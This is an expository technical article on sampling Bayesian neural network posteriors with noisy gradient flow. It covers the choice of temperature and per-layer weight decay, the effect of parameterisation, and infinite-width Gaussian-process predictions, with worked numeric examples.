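# Sampling Bayesian neural networks with noisy gradient flow: temperature, weight decay and the limit of large width

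## Background: random networks, Bayes' rule and added noise

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Its prediction is an average over the networks that are plausible given the data, and the spread among those networks is a measure of uncertainty. For most networks the distribution has no usable formula, so one has to draw samples from it. One way to do this is much like ordinary training. It runs gradient descent on the loss while pulling each weight towards zero and adding random noise to it. This process is called noisy gradient flow or, in physics, Langevin dynamics.

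*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats a neural network as a physical system in which the loss is an energy, the weights are the microscopic parts, and the strength of the noise is a temperature. A very large network corresponds to a very large physical system, whose fluctuations average out, which is why the networks with exact answers are often the extremely wide ones.

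### A network and its training

A feed-forward network turns an input x, a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, φ(u) = max(0, u). With one hidden layer, a single output and no constant terms (biases), the network computes

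f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to N.

The vector wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, the number aⱼ is its output weight, and N is the width. We write θ for all the weights together. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into another before the final sum.

Training needs n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and a measure of error. The squared-error loss is

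L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeated small steps in the direction of steepest decrease. As the steps shrink towards zero, the jagged path becomes a smooth one, called gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The loss never rises along such a path, and the weights approach a point where the slope is zero. That point depends on the starting weights.

Brownian motion is the standard model of continuous random jitter. A Brownian path B(t) starts at zero, its movements over separate stretches of time are independent, and the movement over a stretch of length s is Gaussian:

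B(t + s) − B(t) has mean 0 and variance s.

The typical distance covered therefore grows with the square root of time, so that going twice as far takes four times as long. Noisy gradient flow combines the two kinds of motion and adds weight decay, a pull of each weight towards zero:

dθ = −(∇L(θ) + γθ) dt + √(2T) dB.

The temperature T sets the strength of the noise, and γ sets the strength of the decay. Each weight gets its own independent Brownian path. The noise keeps the weights moving, but their distribution can settle, in the sense that a histogram of the weights over a long run stops changing.

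The experimenter deliberately adds the noise in this equation. It is Brownian and equally strong in every direction, which makes exact statements possible. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is also noisy, because each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, but the size of that noise varies with direction and with the current weights. Huang and Deng point out that it therefore need not lead to any simple equilibrium.

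The running example is a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, with a single training input x of length 1 and label 1. The test input x′ also has length 1 and lies at 60 degrees to x. Under the prior, each input weight is Gaussian with variance 1 and each output weight is Gaussian with variance 1/N. The loss is ½(f(x) − 1)², and the task is to predict f(x′).

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

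Bayesian inference treats the unknown weights as random quantities. The prior p(θ) is their distribution before the data; in the running example it is the Gaussian just described. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed labels D if the weights were θ. Suppose that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The likelihood is then proportional to exp(−L(θ)/σ²), so a small loss and a high likelihood are the same thing, and σ² sets how much misfit is tolerable. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the labels are known:

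p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

To predict the label y′ at a new input x′, one averages over the posterior:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. It differs from the prediction of the single most probable network because it includes all the weight settings that agree at the training inputs, and these can disagree elsewhere.

Neither formula can be used directly for a network, because the denominator p(D) is an integral of likelihood times prior over all the weights. For a network with a hundred weights, a grid with ten values per weight would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. In linear regression the integral is easy because the log posterior is quadratic in the weights, which makes the posterior Gaussian. A network multiplies weights by one another, so its log posterior is no longer quadratic.

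In the running example, the posterior is not Gaussian even at width 1. The network's output is a·max(0, u), where u = w·x is the hidden unit's weighted sum at the training input. The weights fit the label exactly when u > 0 and au = 1, which is one branch of a hyperbola. When σ² is small, much of the posterior lies along this curved ridge, and the prior makes the ridge highest at a = u = 1. In the half of the space where u is negative, the unit is off and the output is zero for every a, so the posterior there is the prior scaled down by a constant.

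In a network with several hidden units, swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so with ten units, every good setting of the weights has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent copies. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) catalogue such symmetries in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight also leaves the function unchanged, although a Gaussian prior makes balanced weights more probable. The same researchers found that, in the simplest linear network, the butterfly-shaped posterior of a single unit becomes rounder and closer to the prior as units are added. Extra width may therefore make the posterior easier to handle, although people usually expect more dimensions to make it harder.

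Sampling avoids the need to compute the denominator p(D). A Markov chain Monte Carlo method takes random steps through weight space, using only ratios of the posterior density or slopes of its logarithm, and p(D) cancels from both. If the steps are chosen correctly, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This is guaranteed only for long runs, and it is often hard to determine how long a run must be. Given S samples θ₁, …, θ_S, the predictive integral is approximated by the average of the S network predictions.

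### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

The prior on the weights is easy to state but hard to interpret, because we have no prior beliefs about individual weights. The important object is the random function that the weights produce, which has a simple description when the network is wide.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If the mean is zero, the process is determined by its kernel, the covariance K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)] between the values at two inputs. A large positive covariance means the two values tend to rise and fall together, so knowing one helps considerably in predicting the other. Given the kernel, predicting from data requires only matrix algebra.

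Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, used the central limit theorem to connect the two subjects. In the notation above, the argument is as follows.

1. Draw the input weights of each unit independently from one distribution, and the output weights independently with mean 0 and variance 1/N.
2. At a fixed input x, the output f(x) is a sum of N terms aⱼφ(wⱼ·x). The terms are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance E[φ(w·x)²]/N.
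3. The variances add up to E[φ(w·x)²], whatever the width. If this number is finite, the central limit theorem applies, and f(x) tends to a Gaussian as N grows.
4. For several inputs, stack the outputs into a vector. This vector is again a sum of N independent, identically distributed vectors, and the multivariate central limit theorem makes the limit jointly Gaussian. That is the definition of a Gaussian process.

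To find the kernel, multiply out f(x) f(x′). Products involving two different units average to zero, because their output weights are independent with mean zero. What remains is

K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)].

This covariance is exact at every width. Only the Gaussian shape needs N to be large.

When the output weights have variance 1/N, the random function stays of order one as units are added, while each unit's share of it vanishes. A fixed variance would make the function grow without limit, and a variance of 1/N² would shrink it to zero. Neal (2022) concludes in the lecture slides *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* that hidden units are "individually of no importance". Neal's alternative is a heavy-tailed prior on the output weights, under which a few units keep a large effect and can act as features found in the data. However, no feasible method exists for computing directly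 with this prior's limiting process.

In the running example, w·x is a standard Gaussian and the ReLU keeps only its positive half, so the prior variance of the output is ½ at the training input x. It is the same at the test input x′. The two outputs have a covariance of about 0.30 and a correlation of 0.61, so the label at x gives some information about the output at x′ but leaves much of it uncertain. A Gaussian describes the output of a narrow network poorly. At width 1, the output at x is exactly zero half of the time, which has probability zero under a Gaussian. At width 10, this happens about once in a thousand draws.

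### From Bayesian networks to noisy training

The Bayesian treatment of neural networks was developed in the early 1990s. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) used it to put error bars on weights and outputs and to compare models of different complexity. MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around one of its peaks. Neal judges that such an approximation does not capture the true posterior very well, and the hyperbola in the running example suggests why. In the 1990s Neal instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that gives the weights momentum so that they travel far between samples. Neal's limit theorem gave no explicit formula for the kernel. In 1996 Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* supplied closed-form formulas for certain activation functions and priors, which made exact prediction with an infinite network possible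 in computing time that grows as n³.

Sampling from finite networks remained slow because every step of the methods then in use required a pass through the whole dataset. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Welling and Teh (2011) proposed taking ordinary gradient steps on small batches and adding Gaussian noise with variance proportional to the step size ε. The error from using batches has variance of order ε², so the added noise dominates as the steps shrink, and the same update rule shifts from optimisation to sampling. They tested the method on a two-parameter mixture model, logistic regression and independent component analysis, but not on a neural network, and warned that shrinking steps slow exploration.

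The limit for deep networks first appeared in print in 2018, in two papers at the same conference. Units in the second hidden layer all receive the same first-layer outputs, so at finite width they are not independent and the central limit theorem does not apply directly. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), by Lee and colleagues, avoids this problem by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved the result with all the layers growing together, which is closer to what happens when someone builds a bigger network. They also compared sampled Bayesian networks of finite width with the matching Gaussian processes on six datasets and found close agreement on five. The networks and datasets were small because sampling took so much computation.

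These results describe random networks and their posteriors, but don't establish what training does. In *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020) connect them to training by noting that gradient descent on the full dataset, with weight decay, added white noise and a vanishing step size, settles into a Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−energy/T). The energy is the loss plus the weight-decay penalty. In function space, this is the distribution of a random network's outputs, reweighted by how well they fit the data. Cohen and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect every property of the weights to reach equilibrium in reasonable time, but consider this more plausible for the average output.

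Researchers still disagree about the practical value of sampling. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes sampling as more faithful to the posterior than the simpler approximations, but computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings. Neal reports an experiment in which 500 iterations for a network with 239,370 parameters took 11 days on one graphics processor. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that this picture is out of date. They say that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the optimisation that found it, and they cite gains over standard baselines, mostly in predictive scores and calibration, for networks of 11 to 73 million parameters. However, a chain that explores only the neighbourhood of a good solution can predict very well and still be far from the full posterior, so better scores alone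 cannot show whether a sampler is correct. A sampler can instead be checked against an independent calculation of the right answer, which the infinite-width limit offers.

To use it, we need to know which posterior training samples from, that is, which prior and label noise correspond to a given temperature and weight decay. We also need to know what happens to that distribution as the width grows while the dataset stays the same.

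## Setting up noisy training so that it samples a chosen posterior

To do Bayesian inference by noisy training, we have to choose the temperature T and the weight decay γ so that the long-run distribution of the weights is the posterior we want. The training equation, once more, is

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt − γθ dt + √(2T) dB.

The loss gradient and the decay are both slopes of a single function, the energy

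E(θ) = L(θ) + γ‖θ‖²/2,

so the equation is the same as dθ = −∇E(θ) dt + √(2T) dB.

### The stationary density

Imagine a huge number of copies of the network, each training with its own noise, and let p(θ, t) be the density of copies at the weights θ at time t. The flux J is the net flow of copies through weight space, and it has two sources. The downhill motion carries a flow of −p∇E. The noise moves each copy at random, but more copies leave a crowded region than enter it, which makes a net flow of −T∇p towards emptier regions. Together,

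J = −p∇E − T∇p.

Training neither creates nor destroys copies, so the density at a point changes only if the flows in and out differ:

∂p/∂t = −∇·J = ∇·(p∇E) + TΔp,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives over all the weights. This is the Fokker–Planck equation, which *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (2021) gives in the same form. Now try the Gibbs density p = exp(−E/T)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes it integrate to one.

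1. Its gradient is ∇p = −p∇E/T.
2. The flow due to the noise is therefore −T∇p = +p∇E.
3. This cancels the downhill flow −p∇E exactly, so J = 0 at every point and the density stays as it is.

The factor of 2 under the square root in the noise term makes this cancellation occur at temperature T. If the noise term were √D dB, the temperature would be D/2.

A density can also be stationary when the flux circulates without accumulating anywhere. Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, describe all the continuous samplers that leave a given density unchanged, many of which have a circulating flux. They also show that the stationary density is unique if the noise acts in every direction, as it does here.

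### What the argument needs

The Gibbs density exists only if Z, the integral of exp(−E/T) over all the weights, is finite. Weight decay ensures this because the squared-error loss is never negative, so for k weights Z is at most the Gaussian integral (2πT/γ)^(k/2). Without decay the integral can diverge. In the running example at width 1, the loss is ½ throughout the half of weight space where the unit is off. With γ = 0 the density would be constant over this infinite volume, so Z would be infinite and the weights would never settle into a stationary distribution.

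The weights must also stay finite for all time. Solutions of some equations reach infinity in a finite time. For example, the solution of dx/dt = x² that starts at 1 does so at t = 1. The flux calculation cannot rule this out, because it applies to one point at a time and would miss copies escaping to infinity. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights stay finite when the loss is non-negative, every weight has some decay, and the gradient of the loss is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it has no jumps or infinitely steep changes. The proof needs no limit on how fast the loss grows for large weights, which matters for networks because multiplying weights together makes the loss grow faster than quadratically.

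This proof does not cover the ReLU, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For losses with such kinks, *Stochastic Langevin Differential Inclusions with Applications to Machine Learning* (2022) expects the Gibbs form but warns that writing it down proves neither existence nor uniqueness. There is good reason to expect this form in the running example, because the density is continuous across each kink and the flux vanishes on both sides. Replacing the ReLU with the smooth function log(1 + exp(bu))/b, which differs from it by at most 0.7/b, gives the full guarantee.

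### Reading off the prior and the label noise

The Gibbs density splits into two factors:

exp(−E/T) = exp(−L/T) × exp(−γ‖θ‖²/(2T)).

The second factor is a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance T/γ for each weight. The first is the likelihood exp(−L/σ²) with label-noise variance σ² = T. To sample a posterior with prior variance s² and label-noise variance σ², we therefore set

T = σ² and γ = σ²/s².

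Training adds noise to the weights, not the labels, but the effect is the same as assuming noisy labels, because the weight noise makes the network's outputs differ from the labels by an amount that T controls. Lowering T at fixed weight decay reduces the assumed label noise and also narrows the prior, because T appears in the formulas for both.

The rule σ² = T holds only if L is half the sum of squared errors, as in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025). Other conventions are just as common. *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (Naveh, Ben David and colleagues, 2021) uses the full sum, *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean, and Tsipory and colleagues use half the mean. If the loss in the code is c times the sum of squared errors,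 matching exp(−c Σ(f − y)²/T) with the Gaussian likelihood exp(−Σ(f − y)²/(2σ²)) gives σ² = T/(2c).

| Loss in the code | Prior variance | Label-noise variance | Label-noise variance for T = 0.01, n = 1,000 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ Σ(f − y)² | T/γ | T | 0.01 | Ringel and colleagues |
| Σ(f − y)² | T/γ | T/2 | 0.005 | Naveh and colleagues |
| (1/2n) Σ(f − y)² | T/γ | nT | 10 | Tsipory and colleagues |
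| (1/n) Σ(f − y)² | T/γ | nT/2 | 5 | Göring and colleagues |

The prior variance is T/γ in every row as long as the decay term in the equation is γθ. If the code instead adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, the penalty's gradient is 2λθ, so γ = 2λ.

Confusing a summed loss with an averaged one causes a much larger error than misplacing a factor of two. If someone copies T = 0.01 from a paper that uses half the sum into code that uses half the mean over 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of the label noise rises from 0.1 to about 3.2. With labels of order one, the data then hardly affect the posterior, because averaging gives all 1,000 examples the combined weight of one. Correcting this requires dividing T by n, and also dividing γ by n to keep the prior unchanged. Dividing the loss, the decay and the temperature all by n only slows the dynamics by a factor of n.

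The same factor appears in the work of Tsipory and colleagues, who need 1/T to grow at least in proportion to n to guarantee a low training loss. Because their loss is averaged, this means that the label-noise variance nT must not grow with the dataset. They argue that some condition of this kind is unavoidable if the labels can be arbitrary.

Such errors have reached published samplers. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists four papers that sampled deep networks at reduced temperatures. One used a temperature of 1/√n because of an implementation mistake, and the original code for another lowered the temperature inadvertently. In a third, each example was counted five times, with data augmentation as an approximate justification.

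"Temperature" also has a slightly different meaning in Wenzel and colleagues' paper. They divide the whole negative log posterior, including the prior, by T, so T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior by definition. A prior variance of s² and a label-noise variance of σ² then become Ts² and Tσ². The meaning of γ also varies between papers. In Wenzel and colleagues' equations, it is the friction of a sampler with momentum, while in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), it is the strength of feature learning. The weight decay in the 2022 paper is a constant λ times the temperature.

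### A check on one weight

A model with a single weight is enough to catch a wrong factor. Let f(x) = θx, with one training input x = 1 and label 1, and set γ = 1 and T = 0.5. The loss is ½(θ − 1)², and the equation becomes

dθ = (1 − 2θ) dt + √(2T) dB, with 2T = 1.

The mean m of θ follows dm/dt = 1 − 2m and settles at 0.5. The variance v follows dv/dt = −4v + 1, where the pull contributes −4v and the noise contributes 2T = 1. It settles at 0.25.

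The posterior can also be calculated with Bayes' rule, which does not involve time. The prior variance is T/γ = 0.5 and the label-noise variance is T = 0.5, so the corresponding precisions (inverse variances) are both 2. Precisions add, so the posterior precision is 4 and the posterior variance is again 0.25. The posterior mean is the label multiplied by its share of the precision, which is 2/4 = 0.5.

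With the full square (θ − 1)² as the loss, the drift is 2 − 3θ, and the same steps give a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.17. The Bayesian calculation gives the same result only if the label-noise variance is T/2 = 0.25. A label-noise variance of 0.5 would give the earlier mean and variance, which would not match the run.

### How the decay must change with width

The output weights of the running example have prior variance 1/N. Setting T/γ = 1/N gives

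γ = TN.

For N = 1,000 and T = 0.01, the decay of the output weights is 10. The input weights have prior variance 1, so their decay is γ = T = 0.01, a thousand times weaker.

In a deeper network, the prior variance of a weight is usually one over the fan-in, the number of inputs to a unit, so the decay for each layer is T times its fan-in. With 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and T = 0.01, the decay is 7.84 for the first layer of weights and 10 for the other two. *Lecture notes* (2026) includes an adjustable constant g in the variance, which is g/d for the first layer, where d is the number of inputs, and g/N for later layers, where N is the hidden-layer width. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) uses the matching decay, T·d/g, in its training equation for a linear model. Biases need their own decay because their prior variance normally does not shrink with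 width.

One could also get a prior variance of 1/N by lowering T and leaving γ alone. Naveh and colleagues scale γ instead to keep the label noise fixed. With γ held at 0.01 and N = 1,000, the temperature would have to fall to 0.00001, and the label-noise variance would fall with it. Networks of different widths would then carry different assumptions about the data, which would confound any comparison between them.

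A decay of 10 may look strong enough to prevent any fitting, but it isn't. Take a wide network from the running example whose output at x is 0, and raise each output weight by 2φ(wⱼ·x)/N. Since φ(wⱼ·x)² averages ½ over the units, these changes together raise the output to 1. The decay penalty grows by

(TN/2) × (4/N²) × (N/2) = T,

which is 0.01 here at any width, while the loss falls by 0.5. Ringel and colleagues make the general point: weights of size 1/√N can still produce an output of order √N if they all pull in the same direction.

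### One decay value for every layer

Many training programs have a single weight-decay setting. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that sampling with different prior variances requires a different decay for each parameter. In the running example, with T = 0.01 and N = 1,000 as before, using a single value can fail badly.

If γ = 0.01 everywhere, every weight has prior variance 1, and the prior variance of the output at x is N/2 = 500 instead of ½. The trained network can still fit the label, but its prediction at the test input, 60 degrees away, has a standard deviation of about 18, which grows without limit as the network gets wider.

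With γ = 10 everywhere, the network barely learns. Every weight now has prior variance 1/N, and the prior variance of the output is 1/(2N) = 0.0005. The average output at the training input is only about 0.05, although the label is 1. This is because a unit with output weight a and input weights w has penalty γ(a² + ‖w‖²)/2, which is at least γ|a|‖w‖ and so at least γ times the size of the unit's contribution to the output. Raising the output from 0 to 1 therefore adds at least 10 to the penalty but reduces the loss by only 0.5. The lowest-energy network is the zero function once the common decay exceeds 1, which happens at a width of 100 when γ = TN.

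The intermediate value γ = T√N, about 0.32, works for this network. It gives both layers prior variance 1/√N, and because ReLU units have a rescaling symmetry, the prior over functions is exactly the one we wanted. This does not carry over to an activation such as tanh. The inputs to the hidden units would shrink as the network widened, and because tanh is nearly linear around zero, the network would become nearly linear.

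Separate decay values are therefore the safer default. They can also be tuned. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) suggests optimising the prior strength of each layer, which enters the training equation as a decay term multiplied by the temperature.

### Putting the width into the network instead

Another way to get the same prior is to write the factor 1/√N into the network:

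f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), with each bⱼ of prior variance 1.

Now γ = T for every weight in the running example, at every width, so a single decay setting is correct. Theorists call this the NTK parameterisation, after the neural tangent kernel explained below. They call the earlier form, where aⱼ has variance 1/N, the standard parameterisation. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) points out that the two are equivalent for the prior.

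The two parametrizations are also equivalent for the posterior. Substituting aⱼ = bⱼ/√N turns the penalty TN·aⱼ²/2 into T·bⱼ²/2 and leaves the loss unchanged. The two energies agree, so the two equilibrium distributions describe the same random functions.

The path to equilibrium is different. In the standard parameterisation, an output weight follows

daⱼ = −(∂L/∂aⱼ) dt − TN aⱼ dt + √(2T) dB.

Translating the equation for bⱼ back into aⱼ gives

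daⱼ = −(1/N)(∂L/∂aⱼ) dt − T aⱼ dt + √(2T/N) dB.

This is the first equation with time slowed by a factor of N. The input weights follow the same equation in both versions. With N = 1,000 and T = 0.01, decay and noise alone would remove an output weight's dependence on its starting value in a time of about 0.1 in the standard version and about 100 in the other. For the input weights, this would take about 100 in both.

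The speed of fitting changes as well. Without noise or decay, the error at the single training input x shrinks at a rate equal to the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. This rate is the neural tangent kernel of x with itself; for two different inputs, the kernel is the inner product of their gradients. At a random start, the standard version has a rate of about N/2 from the output weights and ½ from the input weights, 500.5 in total, so changes to the output weights account for nearly all the fitting. In the NTK version, each layer contributes ½, for a total rate of 1.

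Tsipory and colleagues' bounds for networks with smooth, bounded activations show the same gap. The guaranteed rate of convergence is proportional to N/n in the standard version and to 1/n in the other. For one hidden layer, their bounds on the remaining loss also differ, with a leading term proportional to nT in the standard version and to n²T in the other. Both versions have the same equilibrium, so this second difference must come from the method of proof.

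The higher speed is not a free gain on a computer, because a steeper equation needs smaller steps.

### Different speeds and different noise in different layers

The NTK version is a special case of preconditioning, which means rescaling the motion of the weights to make some of them faster or slower. Let D be a fixed matrix that is symmetric and positive definite; in the simplest case it is just one positive number for each layer. The preconditioned equation is

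dθ = −D∇E dt + √(2TD) dB.

Its flux is −D(p∇E + T∇p), and the Gibbs density makes the bracket zero as before. Tsipory and colleagues note that the bracket is zero for any fixed D. Choosing D = 1/N for the output weights and 1 for the input weights turns the standard version into the NTK version.

The factor D has to multiply the loss gradient and the decay, and its square root has to multiply the noise. It is easy to raise one layer's learning rate and forget to scale its noise. In the one-weight model, multiplying the drift by 4 and leaving the noise alone keeps the mean at 0.5 but cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.0625. Doubling the noise term as well restores the variance to 0.25.

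If the layers have different temperatures and the drift is not rescaled, no Gibbs density describes the distribution of the weights in a model with several weights, because the layers interact through the loss. Noise in one layer disturbs the output, which changes the gradients of a quieter layer. Energy then flows steadily between the two layers, as heat flows between bodies at different temperatures. The weights may still settle into a stationary distribution, but it is not the posterior that T and γ were meant to produce. The way to give the layers different priors is to change their weight decay and keep T the same for all of them.

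Optimisers such as RMSprop adapt each weight's speed to recent gradients, which makes D depend on θ. Ma and colleagues show that the drift then needs an extra term, whose i-th component is T Σⱼ ∂Dᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ. For a single weight, omitting this term changes the stationary density from exp(−E/T) to exp(−E/T)/D(θ), up to a constant, so the sampler spends too much time where it moves slowly. Wenzel and colleagues report that an earlier adaptive sampler omitted the term in practice because it took a lot of computation. Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate D from a few batches and hold it fixed for about one pass through the data before re-estimating it.

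## Computing the prediction of an infinitely wide network

For an infinitely wide network, we can compute the predictions of the chosen posterior without sampling. We first compute the kernel of the random network and then condition on the labels.

### The kernel, layer by layer

Let each weight have prior variance σ_w² divided by its fan-in, and let each bias have prior variance σ_b². The weighted sums in the first hidden layer are linear in the weights, so they are Gaussian at every width. With d inputs, their covariance at x and x′ is

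K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d.

A weighted sum in the next layer adds up one term for each hidden unit. If there are many units, this sum is close to Gaussian too. The same reasoning applies at every later layer, which gives the recursion

K_ℓ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)].

Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_{ℓ−1}(x, x) and K_{ℓ−1}(x′, x′), and covariance K_{ℓ−1}(x, x′). *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* applies this step once for each hidden layer, and the final result is the NNGP kernel of the output. The proof by Matthews and colleagues requires the activation to grow at most linearly, |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|, which holds for the ReLU and most other common activations.

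For the ReLU, the expectation has a closed form:

E[φ(u) φ(v)] = (1/2π) √(K_{ℓ−1}(x, x) K_{ℓ−1}(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where cos θ is the correlation of u and v. To derive it for unit variances, write u = r cos ψ and v = r cos(ψ − θ), where the angle ψ is uniform and r² has mean 2. Both variables are positive on an arc of length π − θ. The integral of cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) over that arc is half of sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ, and multiplying by 2/(2π) gives the formula. Matthews and colleagues credit it to Cho and Saul, who published it in 2009 with a faulty argument for applying it repeatedly. The recursion itself was nevertheless correct.

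Other activations may need numerical integration. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* rescales all inputs to the same length, so the expectation depends on only one variance and one correlation. The same table of precomputed values can then be used for every pair of inputs and every layer. Computing the kernel matrix this way usually takes less time than the matrix algebra that follows.

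In the running example the input weights have variance 1 instead of 1/d, so K₀ is simply x·x′, which is 1 for an input with itself and 0.5 for the two inputs together. The ReLU formula turns these into 0.5 and 0.3045. Because the ReLU halves the variance at each layer, people usually double the weight variance to compensate. From here on, the output weights of the example have prior variance 2/N instead of 1/N, and their decay is γ = TN/2. The kernel values are then

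K(x, x) = K(x′, x′) = 1 and K(x, x′) = 0.609.

A second hidden layer would raise the correlation to 0.684 and a third to 0.738. The correlation approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, and in the limit any function drawn from the prior has the same output for two inputs of the same length.

### From the kernel to a prediction

Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k the vector of kernel values between the test input and the training inputs, and y the vector of labels. Under the infinite-width prior, the labels and the test output are jointly Gaussian, and the label noise adds T to each diagonal entry of K. The standard rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others gives the posterior mean and variance of f(x′):

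mean = kᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹ y,

variance = K(x′, x′) − kᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹ k.

The variance of a new noisy label at x′ is larger by T.

With one training example the matrices are single numbers. At T = 0.1, the running example has

mean = 0.609 × 1/1.1 = 0.554,

variance = 1 − 0.609²/1.1 = 0.663.

The standard deviation is 0.81, so the output at x′ is still very uncertain given only one labelled input 60 degrees away. At the training input, the mean is 0.909 and the variance is 0.091. The mean is below the label because part of the label could be noise. With the original output variance of 1/N, the test mean would be 0.507 and the variance 0.345, so omitting a factor of two in the prior changes the error bar much more than the mean.

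As T approaches zero with the prior held fixed, the test mean approaches 0.609 and the variance approaches 0.629. The variance stays positive because many functions that fit the label at x exactly take different values at x′.

The predicted mean depends on the labels, but the variance does not. If the label were 100 instead of 1, the mean would be a hundred times larger and the variance would stay the same, even though such a label is very improbable under the prior. If the network had several outputs, they would also be independent of each other in the limit of infinite width, although they share all their hidden units.

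### Why the posterior converges as well as the prior

Neal's limit theorem and its extensions to deep networks concern random networks before they have seen any data. It does not follow automatically that the posterior of a wide network approaches the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process, since conditioning on data singles out functions that may be rare under the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that it does under mild conditions:

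- The prior over functions converges weakly as N grows. This means that E[h(f)] converges for every bounded continuous function h.
- The labels depend on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs.
- The likelihood ℓ is a continuous, bounded function of those outputs, and is the same function at every width.
- The average of ℓ under the limiting prior is positive.

The exact posterior over functions then converges weakly to the posterior built from the limiting prior and the same likelihood. For squared error, the likelihood is ℓ = exp(−L/T), which is continuous and never exceeds 1. The theorem also covers classification with a softmax output, where the limiting posterior is no longer Gaussian.

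The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, a posterior average is a ratio of two prior averages. For a network of width N,

E_N[h(f) | D] = E_N[h(f) ℓ(f)] / E_N[ℓ(f)].

1. The likelihood is bounded and continuous, so the denominator converges to its value under the limiting prior.
2. The product hℓ is also bounded and continuous, so the numerator converges too.
3. The limit of the denominator is positive, so the ratio converges to the ratio of the limits, which is the posterior average of h under the limiting prior.

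Convergence of the posterior mean and variance requires one more condition, because f and f² are unbounded. For example, a variable that equals N with probability 1/N and is otherwise 0 converges weakly to 0, yet its mean is 1 for every N. Hron and colleagues rule this out by requiring the prior average of |h(f)| to converge to its limiting value. In the running example, this holds for h = f² because the prior variance of the output is exactly 1 at every width, and it then holds for h = f as well. The posterior mean and variance at x′ therefore approach 0.554 and 0.663.

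The theorem is about functions. The limiting distribution of the individual weights is a separate matter.

### A growing dataset or a changing temperature

The denominator in the proof is the evidence, which we can write as Z. Under a Gaussian-process prior, it is

Z = exp(−½ yᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹ y) / √det(I + K/T).

In the running example at T = 0.1, the evidence Z is 0.19. Each additional training example multiplies the likelihood by a factor of at most one, so Z cannot increase. If the labels come from the model, the logarithm of Z falls on average by at least ½ per example, and with 100 examples Z is typically below 10⁻²¹.

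For any fixed dataset the evidence is still positive, so the theorem applies. If the dataset grows with the network, however, the likelihood is a different function at every width and the evidence tends to zero. The proof then divides one quantity that tends to zero by another, and errors in the prior probabilities of very rare functions, which do not matter for a single label, could determine the result.

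A temperature that depends on the width also breaks the assumption of a fixed likelihood, and the limit can then be wrong. For an extreme example, suppose that the label in the running example is 0, that T = 10⁻ᴺ, and that the weight decay changes with T to keep the prior fixed. With probability 2⁻ᴺ, all N hidden units are off at x and the output is exactly 0. To fit equally well, any other network must have an output within about √T ≈ 3.2⁻ᴺ of zero, which is far less probable. As N grows, the posterior therefore concentrates on networks whose units are all off at the training input. At x′ these networks have an output variance of 0.39, whereas the Gaussian-process formula gives 0.63 as T tends to zero.

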